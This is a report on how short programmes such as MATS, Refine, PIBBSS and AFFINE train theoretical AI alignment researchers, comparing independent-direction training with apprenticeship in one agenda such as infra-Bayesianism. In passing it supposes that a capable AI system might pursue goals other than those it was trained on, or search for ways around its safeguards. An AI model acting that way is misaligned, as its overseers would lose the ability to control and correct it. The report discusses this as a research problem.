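# Teaching general research method or apprenticing people in one agenda: two ways of training theoretical AI alignment researchers

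## What theoretical alignment research is and how people enter it

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues what people intend, even when it is more capable than the people who built it. Theoretical alignment research, which some practitioners call conceptual alignment research, tackles this problem mainly through argument, definition and proof, with experiments in a supporting role. Since 2021, a handful of short programmes have trained newcomers to do this research. Some ask them to find their own research directions, while others place them under a mentor to extend a framework the mentor has been building for years.

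### The alignment problem

Vanessa Kosoy, who left a career in software to work on the mathematics of alignment, explained in an interview with Will Petillo why she thinks the problem is hard. People care about love, friendship and beauty because of accidents of evolution, and most minds that could be built would care about none of these things. Capability is much easier to get than human values, because a process that keeps selecting for success in an open world, even one as crude as natural selection, will eventually produce capable agents, and no comparable force pulls those agents towards human values. Engineers working by trial and error could therefore build very capable systems well before they know how to direct them.

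Petillo asked whether it helps that today's systems learn from human data. Kosoy granted that it does, but doubted that it is enough. The world would need systems that are not only harmless but also strong enough to defend it against dangerous ones. Those systems would have to plan at a level beyond anything recorded in human data, and nobody knows whether they would still behave as well as the data had taught them to. Patching faults as they appear works tolerably for chatbots, but not once a single failure is a global catastrophe.

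Her case for theory follows from this. A measured trend can fail without warning, and only someone who knows why it holds can predict when it will break. Kosoy contrasts climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, with AI, where researchers have something closer to a bare correlation. Algorithms are also mathematical objects, so a theorist can study kinds that nobody has built yet. The leading laboratories, however, have advanced largely by experiment, and Kosoy admits that her kind of theory has had little contact with experimental work. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that brings scientists and philosophers into the field, concluded after its first year that foundational work of this sort contributes to safety mostly indirectly. A theorist may wait years for evidence that confirms or refutes an idea, and meanwhile depends on the judgement of other theorists,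 which for a newcomer usually means that of whoever runs the training.

### What a theorist does all day

The organisers of MATS, a mentorship programme that began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), once gave a working definition of alignment theory, which was to "reason about alignment from first principles" instead of running experiments. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a long argument that training can produce a system whose goals differ from the one its designers trained it on.

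Most of the work is making loose ideas exact. In *MATS Models* (2022), John Wentworth, a MATS mentor, describes the hard step as turning a vague concept or story into a statement so precise that an intuitive argument becomes a proof. For example, an "agent" is informally something that has goals, learns about its surroundings and makes plans. A theorist replaces the goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the learning with a rule for updating probabilities. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this to an extreme in a model called AIXI. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a possible account of how the world works and gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs that fit its observations so far.

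Then the theorist looks for flaws in the definition. No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs never halt and no general method can identify them all. The model also assumes that the world is simpler than the agent. It leaves open which reward to give the agent, and for that reason Kosoy calls AIXI very unsafe, though she also regards it as the strongest agent imaginable under its assumptions. To work on one of these flaws, a researcher proposes a weaker definition that avoids it, tries that definition on small cases, and tries to prove, for instance, how much data the new kind of agent needs before it acts well. Kosoy was finishing a paper with such bounds for one very simple case when Petillo interviewed her.

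MATS's *Agent Foundations*, which describes Kosoy's group within the programme, asks for people who can prove difficult original theorems, turn an informal problem into a rigorous one, and search the literature for existing work. Those skills fairly describe Kosoy's daily work, but not every researcher's. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, who ran the company's incubator Refine, argues that newcomers don't need to master mathematics and philosophy, since much good conceptual work uses only the basics of either.

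### A field without a paradigm

Alignment theorists disagree about how much mathematics their work requires, and they do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success. Such a field is called pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, for whom a mature science has a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements from which students learn what a good problem and a good solution look like. Alignment has no paradigm in this sense. Even within agent foundations, which tries to say mathematically what agents are, Kosoy lists several approaches that start from different branches of mathematics.

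Instead, the field has research agendas, each a connected set of questions, concepts and methods that one researcher or group pursues over years. Two recur throughout the debate on training. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. It is part of Kosoy's wider learning-theoretic agenda. Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda is built on the hypothesis that many different minds converge on the same high-level concepts.

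Organisers on both sides accept that the field is in this state but draw opposite conclusions about how to train newcomers. SERI (2022) reasoned that if nobody knows which agenda will succeed, a programme should support many, so that they do not all fail for the same reason, and should start each newcomer on a mentor's agenda. Shimi reasoned that since none of the existing approaches looks like a full solution, the field most needs people who will start new ones. Wentworth thinks theorists agree more than they appear to. He says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant reached essentially the same subproblem by very different paths. He calls it ontology identification, which roughly means finding what in an AI system's internal model corresponds to the things people care about. If he is right, a programme could steer newcomers towards that subproblem without having them adopt anyone's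 whole framework. But three people are a small sample, and it is Wentworth himself who judges their problems to be the same.

### Five features of a training programme

Kosoy entered without any programme. She read work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the forum LessWrong, posted her own ideas there, received invitations to workshops, and eventually MIRI began to pay her. That route suits people who can work alone and unpaid for a long time. SERI believed that many capable people were held back because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the risk. Shimi added that a beginner working alone gets almost no feedback. The programmes all try to remove these obstacles but differ in five features.

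Training programs differ most visibly in who chooses the research problem. In the MATS trial of late 2021, successful scholars were to take a problem from a list by their one mentor, Evan Hubinger. Participants in Refine had to produce their own ideas. In SERI's winter 2022 cohort, mentors chose the direction at the start, and scholars were to develop an independent one over the following months (SERI, 2022).

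A mentor can act like a doctoral supervisor working in their own subject, or like a generalist who questions any idea and has none of their own to promote. Either way, mentors give few hours. Kosoy offered her MATS group a one-hour video call each week, replies to messages within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. SERI regarded mentors' time as its scarcest resource, and would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

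Teaching may cover one agenda and its mathematics, the history and philosophy of science, general research skills, or a survey of the field. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a four-week survey course, the Intensive, which introduces students to many frameworks without committing them to one. The first edition had twenty modules, one a day, ranging from deep learning to agent foundations.

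Admission deserves more attention than organisers usually give it. Kosoy sets applicants mathematical problems. Shimi ranked being "relentlessly resourceful" first among the selection criteria and an understanding of alignment third. PIBBSS looked for graduate-level researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy. These differences make the programmes' results hard to compare. If Kosoy's trainees go on to prove more theorems than Shimi's, one reason will be that she looked for people with experience proving theorems.

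Success can mean good research by the end of the programme, a changed career, or progress on the mentor's agenda. PIBBSS counted the first two, and judged that 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress. Kosoy's goal for her small laboratory, stated in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is to train a new researcher and produce papers in its focus areas.

| | Refine, 2022 | PIBBSS, 2022 | Wentworth's MATS group, 2022 | Kosoy's MATS group and laboratory |
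|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The participant | Fellow and mentor together | Participants, around themes Wentworth sets | Kosoy's agenda fixes the area |
| What the mentor does | A generalist criticises each idea | An alignment researcher advises on a joint interest | Runs workshops and comments on the results | Supervises work on her own agenda |
| What is taught | Philosophy of science and ways of reasoning about alignment | Introduction to AI risk | General research skills | The agenda and its mathematics |
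| Who is admitted | Resourceful people with unusual ideas | Researchers from other disciplines | People strong in theory, experiment or writing | Research mathematicians |
| How success is judged | Established theorists assess the output | Research progress and changed careers | Whether participants become strong researchers | New results within the agenda |

Refine and Kosoy's group are at opposite ends of nearly every row. The other two fit neither end. PIBBSS fellows each brought their own discipline but worked with an alignment specialist. Wentworth has an agenda as definite as Kosoy's, but he spent the training weeks of his 2022 group on skills he thinks are useful in any theoretical work. Even Refine was less independent of these agendas than its design suggests, because Kosoy and Wentworth were among the five researchers who agreed to assess its participants' work.

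The range is just as wide inside MATS, whose *Summer 2026* describes its streams (groups under one or more mentors). Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, settles on a topic with each scholar by the second week. The Alignment Research Center weighs its own research goals against the scholar's preferences. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholars. SERI also said from the start that it wanted scholars who could eventually pursue original agendas, which Shimi wanted too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether independence comes before apprenticeship or grows out of it.

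### Programmes from 2021 to 2026

- **Late 2021:** SERI runs a six-week trial of MATS, ten hours a week, with Hubinger as the only mentor.
- **Summer 2022:** The first full-scale MATS cohort has 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Wentworth is one of the mentors. PIBBSS holds its first fellowship, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors.
- **August to October 2022:** Refine runs its first cohort, of five people.
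- **Winter 2022–23:** MATS grows to 58 fellows and 17 mentors, as MATS's *Winter 2023* records. SERI's call for applications lists both Kosoy and Wentworth.
- **Winter 2023–24:** The fifth MATS cohort has 63 scholars and 20 mentors.
- **April 2026:** Iliad teaches its first Intensive, to 16 students from 40 applicants.
- **Summer 2026:** MATS plans for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. PIBBSS meets in London, and Iliad starts a mentored fellowship alongside its course.
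- **28 September to 4 December 2026:** MATS holds its first autumn cohort, on the dates that MATS (2026) announced.
- **November 2026 to March 2027:** PIBBSS (2026) schedules its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town, until February. The last of the new fellowship cohorts that Iliad (2026) announced ends in March.

Some of MATS's growth has been outside theory. The T in its name once stood for theory, but by 2026 theory was one of seven tracks, alongside others such as policy, systems security and biosecurity.

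### What counts as a durable researcher

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure does not show how many theorists the programme has produced. The 75% could include a person who spent a summer on infra-Bayesianism and now tests chatbots for a laboratory. This report uses a narrower measure, whether someone becomes a durable researcher, meaning that they still do theoretical alignment research several years after training and that other people use their work.

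The years matter because early signs mostly reflect the programme itself. MATS offers funded extensions of six to twelve months, so a scholar may still have programme funding and the same mentor a year after the main programme ends. MATS followed up its spring 2024 extension scholars about five months after the programme, which is long enough to count publications but too short to see who can find problems without a mentor. PIBBSS had seen no sign that fellows from distant fields would drift away, but said it was largely too early to tell. Wentworth thought he would need about a year, not three months, just to pass on skills like his own. After that, other theorists still need time to read a new result and build on it.

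People in the field disagree about how long it has before AI becomes dangerous. Kosoy, speaking before the advances of 2025 and 2026, expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, while Iliad gave short timelines as its reason for adding cohorts in 2026. If Iliad is right, organisers have to choose a training method before the evidence on durability is in. As of December 2026, only the 2021 to 2023 cohorts are old enough to provide any.

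## The case for training people to find their own research directions

Adam Shimi designed Refine around an argument about what alignment research lacked. Conjecture published the argument in July 2022, shortly before Refine's first participants arrived. PIBBSS rests on similar reasoning, as does AFFINE, a month-long seminar that first ran in 2026. The three programmes differ over where new research directions come from.

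### Shimi's argument

Shimi thought no existing approach to alignment looked sufficient, though many were worth building on. He argued that in fields where evidence is hard to come by, important discoveries usually draw on many people who describe the problem in different ways. Each uncovers part of the answer, and someone may put the parts together at the end. Such discoveries rarely come from one genius who sees past the irrelevant details. For detailed cases he pointed readers to the chapters on electrolysis and chemical atomism in *Is Water H2O?*, by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. If alignment is a problem of this kind, it needs a wider range of approaches as well as more people. Shimi looked to conceptual researchers for that range, because most new ways of posing the problem come from them.

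Shimi named three obstacles to explain why the field had so few such researchers, and the one that most shaped Refine concerns what mentors pass on. Nearly every attempt to train conceptual researchers relied on established ones, and he agreed that this had many benefits. But a newcomer who learns the field from one person also absorbs that person's *ontological commitments*, or assumptions about what the problem consists of. Suppose a student spends a first year with a mentor who models AI as a single agent that learns about its surroundings and maximises a reward. The student learns to ask how fast the agent learns and what its reward should be. A disaster that arises from thousands of competing systems, with no single one at fault, is hard to describe with this model. To study it, the student would have to question the model itself, and Shimi thought early mentorship makes that hard.

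He called the apprenticeship design the "accelerated PhD model" and counted MATS and the latest edition of AI Safety Camp, which he had helped to run, as examples. He also thought that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, was strongly influenced by the views of Richard Ngo, the researcher behind it.

Another obstacle was a set of "misguided requirements" that Shimi kept hearing from organisers and applicants. They believed that a conceptual researcher must know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, and have a background in machine learning. Shimi rejected the demand for advanced mathematics and philosophy, and answered that the field has more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas matter more than complete coverage. A newcomer can also pick up the relevant parts of machine learning and work on approaches that depend less on current systems. Anyone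 who took the three requirements seriously would spend years on the same preparation as everyone else, which is unlikely to lead to an unusual view.

The last obstacle was a lack of feedback. Even established researchers got little of it on the Alignment Forum, where theorists post their work. Most useful criticism came from private conversation with other researchers, whom a beginner usually does not know. The people best placed to criticise a newcomer's ideas also have commitments that the newcomer would absorb. Shimi's solution was the *generalist mentor*, who has no agenda to pass on but understands the problem well enough to find value and faults in almost any approach. He took the role himself, which also saved established researchers time.

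### Productive mistakes

A generalist mentor needs a standard for judging ideas, most of which will fail. Shimi had described one three months earlier, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He took the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Together they formulated the conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved on the way to Fermat's last theorem. A productive mistake is an idea that is wrong or incomplete as a solution but uncovers part of the answer or clarifies why the problem is hard. One example is Copernicus's model of the solar system, which at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Researchers in computational complexity have also learned more by asking why proofs are hard to find than by waiting for clean solutions.

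When critiquing a research agenda, Shimi tried to work out what it could grow into, a habit he borrowed from the investor Paul Graham, who does this with unimpressive startup ideas. He worried that Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism did not address how to infer human values, and that its generality made it hard to share. He also thought it well suited to agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world, and expected its mathematics to produce further progress. He doubted that John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis was true, but valued how it recast the old worry that slightly wrong values lead to terrible outcomes. He wanted both lines of work to continue.

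The standard also favours variety over talent. Each approach to a problem yields less as people keep using it, so ten copies of the best researcher would soon make the same discoveries. Shimi's example was Einstein, whom he considered a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what physicists' existing knowledge implied.

The history is good evidence that a field benefits from many approaches, but weaker evidence that newcomers can supply them. By Shimi's own account, Einstein built on a long series of failed attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism, which he knew because he had learned the physics of his day. Chemists could also use experiments to decide which half-right theory to keep, while alignment theorists rely mostly on each other's opinions. Shimura, who admired Taniyama's gift, said he had tried to imitate it and found it hard. Shimi accepted that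 most new ideas would be worthless, but bet that fast, informed criticism could make up for the lack of experiments.

### How Refine worked

Shimi modelled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator. The charitable Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, and Conjecture ran its operations, first in France and then at Conjecture's London offices. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing.

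Shimi's first selection criterion was being "relentlessly resourceful", Graham's phrase for founders who keep trying new things when they meet an obstacle. The second was access to strange and different ideas. Understanding of alignment came last because anyone who applied would already have a minimal grasp of it.

He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. None was British or American. Although the programme sought fresh perspectives, only one of the five was fairly new to alignment. Two already had deep contact with the field, and two had thought about alignment a good deal on their own.

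Before the start, the group read five posts that disagree about where the danger lies and how to study it:

- Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failures Look Like*, on disasters that many interacting systems cause together
- John Wentworth, *Why Agent Foundations?*, on the case for a mathematical theory of agents
- Evan Hubinger, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, on how to argue that a training method will produce a safe system
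- Paul Christiano, *My research methodology*, on proposing an algorithm and then searching for a plausible story in which it fails
- Nate Soares, *A central AI alignment problem*, on the fear that a system's abilities will extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not

Readers of all five could see that researchers who take the same risk seriously start from different descriptions of it, and so could recognise that each description is a choice.

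Participants spent the first two weeks on reading, presentations and debate. Week one covered the history and philosophy of science, with sessions on productive mistakes, pluralism and what Shimi called epistemological vigilance, the habit of checking whether the usual conditions for scientific progress hold in alignment. Week two covered the epistemology of alignment, or how anyone could know that a proposed solution works. It included a map of existing research and Shimi's account of the core difficulty, which he called "unbounded atomic optimization". He wanted to steer participants towards the central questions while leaving them plenty of room. His guidance was a milder influence than a mentor's full agenda, but all five participants received it.

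Ten weeks of repeated criticism followed. A participant came up with an idea, explored it, and then discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it even if it was mistaken, and where it failed. They closed the idea if nobody could see how to improve or extend it, if it had no bearing on alignment, or if it was relevant but could wait. The participant then wrote up the closed idea and started on a new one. If the idea stayed open, the next round began with the questions the criticism had raised.

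The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists posts from at least three "blog post days", among them Bricman's proposal to tie an AI system's internal representations to human ones. Chin Ze Shen's *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* is a good test case for the procedure. Engineers who build reactors or aircraft list the ways a design could fail, add margins and backups, and learn from accidents. Under the first heading, a critic would note the assumptions that designers can list the important failures in advance and that they will survive enough small accidents to learn from them. The interesting part is that engineers name a specific failure before proposing a safeguard. The idea fails where the system is cleverer than its designers, because such a system, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around the safeguards.

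If that objection left nothing to build on, Shen would write up the idea and drop it. But the objection might suggest a narrower question to start the next round, such as what a safety margin could mean when the thing it contains is searching for gaps. Another of Shen's posts is titled *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*. Refine's loop was meant to lead people to that kind of discovery in weeks, when it might take someone working alone years.

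At the end, participants wrote up their work and got help with grant applications or jobs. The outside assessors were Kosoy, Wentworth, Hubinger, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar. Each had agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether they found it exciting. Participants were therefore judged partly on whether people with existing frameworks could see the point of a new one.

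Shimi worried that constant assessment would make it harder to pursue unlikely ideas, since someone who does so can already go years without visible results and lose the respect of peers. He therefore assessed participants only when selecting them and in the review afterwards, and tried only to help during the programme. Some judging remained, because he still took part in deciding which ideas to close. He later changed his mind about parts of the model.

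### PIBBSS and ideas from other disciplines

Shimi asked participants to invent a new way of seeing the problem, while PIBBSS, now called PrincInt (short for Principles of Intelligence), looks for people who already have one. Its fellows study intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems, markets or societies, and the organisers hope that some knowledge from these fields will apply to AI. Shimi thought PIBBSS complemented Refine by adding diversity, though it did not directly produce conceptual researchers, and that its fellows might make good candidates for later Refine cohorts.

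PIBBSS had 121 applicants for its first fellowship, in 2022. It gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. Roughly five of the fellows were philosophers, four worked in neuroscience or cognitive science, four in physics and complex systems, and three in biology. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. Only four had technical knowledge of AI risk, and six knew almost nothing about it. The program therefore began with a six-week reading group. Fellows then did twelve weeks of research with a mentor, with retreats near Oxford and Prague that covered some of the same topics as Refine's first two weeks, including epistemological vigilance.

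The organisers sorted the results by research area. About half of the projects dealt with the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems, such as the theory of agency or the behaviour of complex systems, and roughly half of those gained real momentum. Projects that tried to apply another discipline to today's machine learning had more trouble, which PIBBSS attributed to vocabulary. A decision theorist already uses nearly the same terms as someone in agent foundations, but an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning must first establish which features of evolution correspond to which features of training, and nobody had worked that out in enough detail. Most of the fellows who managed it already knew machine learning.

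This fits Shimi's view of the machine-learning requirement, because he had only said that people could do without it if they avoided work on current systems. It also shows the drawback of that exemption, since an outsider's idea may succeed in abstract theory but never reach the systems that companies build. The evidence is limited, however, because the difficult category had about five projects and the organisers themselves were the judges.

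PIBBSS also found that fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure, and it became less willing to accept people without graduate-level training. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2023 reports that fellows had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the first cohort. There were 18 fellows and 11 mentors that summer, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only when they liked the proposed direction and had good evidence that the person could work alone, and they judged that it went well. These fellows had already learned to do research elsewhere, typically during a doctorate. Their success is good evidence that trained researchers can choose their own problems in a new field, but it doesn't show whether beginners can.

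By 2023, the projects ranged widely. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm to satisfy the informal requirements of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its evidence. He found one that met many of the requirements but missed some important ones. Matthew Lutz, who had studied predatory army ants, asked what abilities groups of language models might develop that no single model has. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how courts could make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a funder who preferred a different vision for MATS picked out Soto's and Weil's work as highlights, and one mentor's agenda probably would not have produced both.

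According to its organisers, the programme's main failing in its first year was that fellows published too little of their progress. Some were aiming for academic papers, which take longer than forum posts. From 2023, each fellow wrote a report at the start, middle and end of the fellowship, setting out a goal, a plan, why the work might matter and how it might fail. The summer ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The organisers thought both changes improved the work.

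From late 2023 they also began to favour more concrete lines of research that they believed in. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 describes more senior fellows, results closer to publication and more work on present-day AI systems. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their projects at 7 out of 10 or higher. But the organisers resolved to restore a better balance of technical and theoretical work in later cohorts, since diversity was supposed to be the programme's strength. By early 2026 PrincInt was recruiting postdoctoral researchers in Toronto to work specifically on the mathematics of AI interpretability, but the fellowship still has no fixed subject. PIBBSS told applicants for the winter cohort in Cape Town that they did not need a project in advance and would develop one with a dedicated mentor.

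### AFFINE and the pressure to produce

PIBBSS asked for more written output and got it, but AFFINE's founders believe that the demand for output keeps newcomers away from the deepest problems. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the seminar, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024.

AFFINE's organisers argue that funders and peers reward results they can easily assess, and that most training programmes last a few months. In a field without agreed concepts, they say, the only reliable way to get such results in that time is to accept somebody else's frame early and solve problems inside it. A frame is a way of posing the problem, including what exists in it and what would count as a solution, which is close to Shimi's idea of ontological commitments. But Shimi blamed mentors, and a programme can change its mentors. If AFFINE is right, a three-month incubator with an evaluation at the end would push people into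 borrowed frames even with a perfect generalist in charge.

The organisers also point to the abilities of AI models, which have become very good at technical problems whose answers a computer can check but, they think, are much less good at deciding which problem to pose. Because training signals are clearer for checkable problems, the organisers expect this gap to persist and the supply of people who can find the right question to become the limit on progress. This would lower the value of teaching someone to prove theorems within an established theory. The account of current models is well supported, but the rest is a forecast, and it also assumes that people can learn to find the right question, which nobody had yet shown.

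AFFINE ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside, with thirty participants. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to join remotely. The call for applications, AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, said not to expect novel research. Participants would choose topics from a list, read about and discuss each one until they understood it, and then teach it to someone else, usually one to one. The organisers required no particular mathematics and preferred honest, fast learners to people with specialist knowledge.

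They relied on peer tutoring partly because good mentors are scarce and partly because they thought that working under a mentor discourages initiative. People who explain an idea to a stranger have to reorganise it, and may notice where the standard account fails. An app let participants list the topics they could explain and book sessions with each other. AFFINE later told prospective funders that talks and workshops filled four days of the week and that participants organised their own sessions on two more. Mentors also took part, including Ngo, Linsefors from Refine, and Kosoy, whose agenda is among the most demanding in the field.

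Several theorists commented on the plan in AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), which the organisers used to raise money. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, objected that the organisers had no model of how people become good at it. His students tended to avoid the hard problem by turning to something with a clear path, such as a linear algebra textbook or all of Kosoy's papers. Bagiński replied that people who know the existing ideas can see which lines of thought fail and why, and that the research skills would come in a year-long fellowship afterwards. Ngo disliked the preference for good team players, which he thought might exclude the best scientists, and wanted participants to leave feeling that alignment is interesting more than that it is hard.

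Mayer's worry had some basis. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants did not believe it. They tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and produce that. One attendee recalled a compulsory session halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop putting so much effort into presentable results. The organisers said they finally solved the problem by telling participants outright that the goal was to work on ambitious theory, where nobody could make much progress in a month.

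A month later the organisers surveyed the participants, who on average gave 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers warned against reading much into these figures. Enthusiasm is common after a month in a chateau with like-minded people, a one-month follow-up cannot measure a long-term effect, and there was no comparison group. Research output is no guide either, because the seminar was designed not to produce any. The organisers defined success as how freely participants came to think, but admitted they could not measure this.

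The organisers never expected one month to be enough. In their funding proposal, they estimated that the seminar alone would have 44% of the value of the full plan, in which about ten participants would continue for another eleven months at a total cost of about $1.6 million. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment for about seven years at MIRI and had mentored Bagiński, wrote that learning to approach the core problem probably takes several years with little feedback, so much of what people gained in a month might go to waste without longer support. A private donor paid for the seminar, but a month after it ended the organisers were still trying to set up the longer fellowship.

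For the second seminar, due in January 2027, they planned fewer scheduled hours, more time at the whiteboard and a curriculum that opens with the hardest problems. They also wanted each participant to have a specific mentor for open-ended guidance.

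## The case for apprenticeship in one research agenda

Vanessa Kosoy mentored at AFFINE's seminar, but she mainly wants more mathematicians to work on her own learning-theoretic agenda (LTA). She explained why in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025), where she proposed to train a few people over the summer.

### Why Kosoy wants more people on one theory

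Kosoy's argument starts from governance. If laws or treaties hold back dangerous AI, they only delay it, and someone still has to work out how to build AI safely in the meantime. Kosoy thinks the best use of that time is to develop a mathematical theory of agents, and she calls the LTA "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem. She considers some other agendas useful too, mostly to the extent that they combine with hers. The LTA already has many "shovel-ready" directions, so a competent mathematician can start on one without first inventing it, and several people can work in parallel, but it lacks the people to do so. When Petillo asked what would bring theory and experiment closer together, she again answered that the field needs more theorists, because experimenters need a theory to connect their work to.

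If she is right, asking a good mathematician to look for a new direction is wasteful. Adam Shimi, who asked people at Refine to do this, expected most of their ideas to be worthless. A trainee who takes one of Kosoy's open problems has better odds of adding something that other people can use.

Some people who share Kosoy's view of theory disagree with her about how much time is left. MIRI, for example, has turned to outreach and policy because it thinks there is too little time to develop the theory. Kosoy expects more time, and thinks the foundations matter in practically any scenario.

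A bigger leap in the argument is from training theorists to training them all in the LTA. Kosoy described to Petillo three ways in which her work could reach real systems, but any good theory of agents could do so in the same ways, which makes them a much weaker reason to choose the LTA for everyone than to train theorists at all. First, researchers may eventually explain why deep learning works, and could then combine that explanation with a theory of agents to prove things about the systems companies build. Second, the theory could lead to new learning algorithms that come with guarantees. If neither happens, engineers could reason by analogy, as they did when they modelled deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate how good each action is, on a simpler method with well-understood mathematics.

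Kosoy needs people who can already do research in mathematics and want to apply that ability to alignment, and there are few of them. She planned to take only two to four participants in 2025. Some time after posting the call, she commented that interest had been modest and asked readers who had decided against applying what had put them off. When she later sought money for a third researcher at CORAL, the small group she runs with Alexander Appel, one of the risks she listed was that the new hire would not be skilled enough.

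### What a framework offers a beginner

Shimi built Refine around fast criticism because beginners get so little of it. A developed mathematical framework gives them another source of feedback, because a student can often find the faulty step in a proof without waiting for an experiment or the next meeting with a mentor. Kosoy told Petillo that physics is so well understood that mathematics alone could plausibly answer all the questions she cares about, though she would like experiments to speed up the work.

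This kind of feedback requires definitions. Someone with a new idea about alignment may spend months without making a claim precise enough to be proven false. An apprentice starts with existing definitions, theorems to check new results against, and a mentor who can guess which problems are too hard.

Outsiders can also check the results, since a conference reviewer can find an error in a proof without having an opinion about alignment. The *Conference Program* for COLT 2026, a leading conference on the mathematics of machine learning, lists Kosoy's talk *Ambiguous Online Learning* alongside talks by researchers from MIT, Tel Aviv University and Google.

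However, a correct proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions. It doesn't show that the definitions describe the AI systems people should worry about, and a beginner still depends on the mentor to judge that. AFFINE's organisers would add that AI models are already best at problems with checkable answers. If so, apprentices get feedback fastest on the part of the work that machines are taking over.

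### What an infra-Bayesian apprentice has to learn

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a weakness in the standard theory of learning. A Bayesian agent begins with a list of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each, called a prior, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a probability above zero, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens. But a true description of the real world is far too complicated to be on any agent's list. The world also contains the agent, which can't hold a complete model of itself and everything else.

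Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, part of an introduction to the theory that she continued at CORAL, gives a simple example of what can go wrong. An agent watches coin flips and assumes that each is an independent toss of a coin with some fixed bias. If it starts out thinking all biases are equally likely, then after *h* heads in *n* flips it assigns a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next flip. Now suppose the flips follow a pattern of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads, so it puts the chance of another at 6/9, or two thirds, but the next eight flips are all tails. The agent makes the same mistake at the end of every run, however much data it sees, because the true pattern was never among its hypotheses.

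Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous shows how an agent can act on such a set. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A Bayesian has to settle on one number for black, or average over the possibilities, which also gives one number. An infra-Bayesian keeps the whole range and judges each bet by its worst case:

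| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

The agent therefore prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Many people choose the same way, though no single probability for black can justify both choices. An ordinary Bayesian would make the first choice only if they thought the chance of black was below 1/3, and the second only if they thought it was above 1/3.

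For learning, the agent needs many such sets and a prior over them. Kosoy gave an example to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Suppose the world is an endless string of zeros and ones in which every second digit is zero and the others follow no rule the agent could compute. One of its hypotheses can be the set of *all* distributions in which every second digit is zero. This hypothesis makes no prediction about the other digits. If the agent can bet on each digit at even odds or pass, it will learn to bet on the digits it can predict and pass on the rest. None of its hypotheses fully describes the world, but this one is true of every second digit. Given some conditions on the sets, the agent eventually does at least as well as the true hypothesis guarantees.

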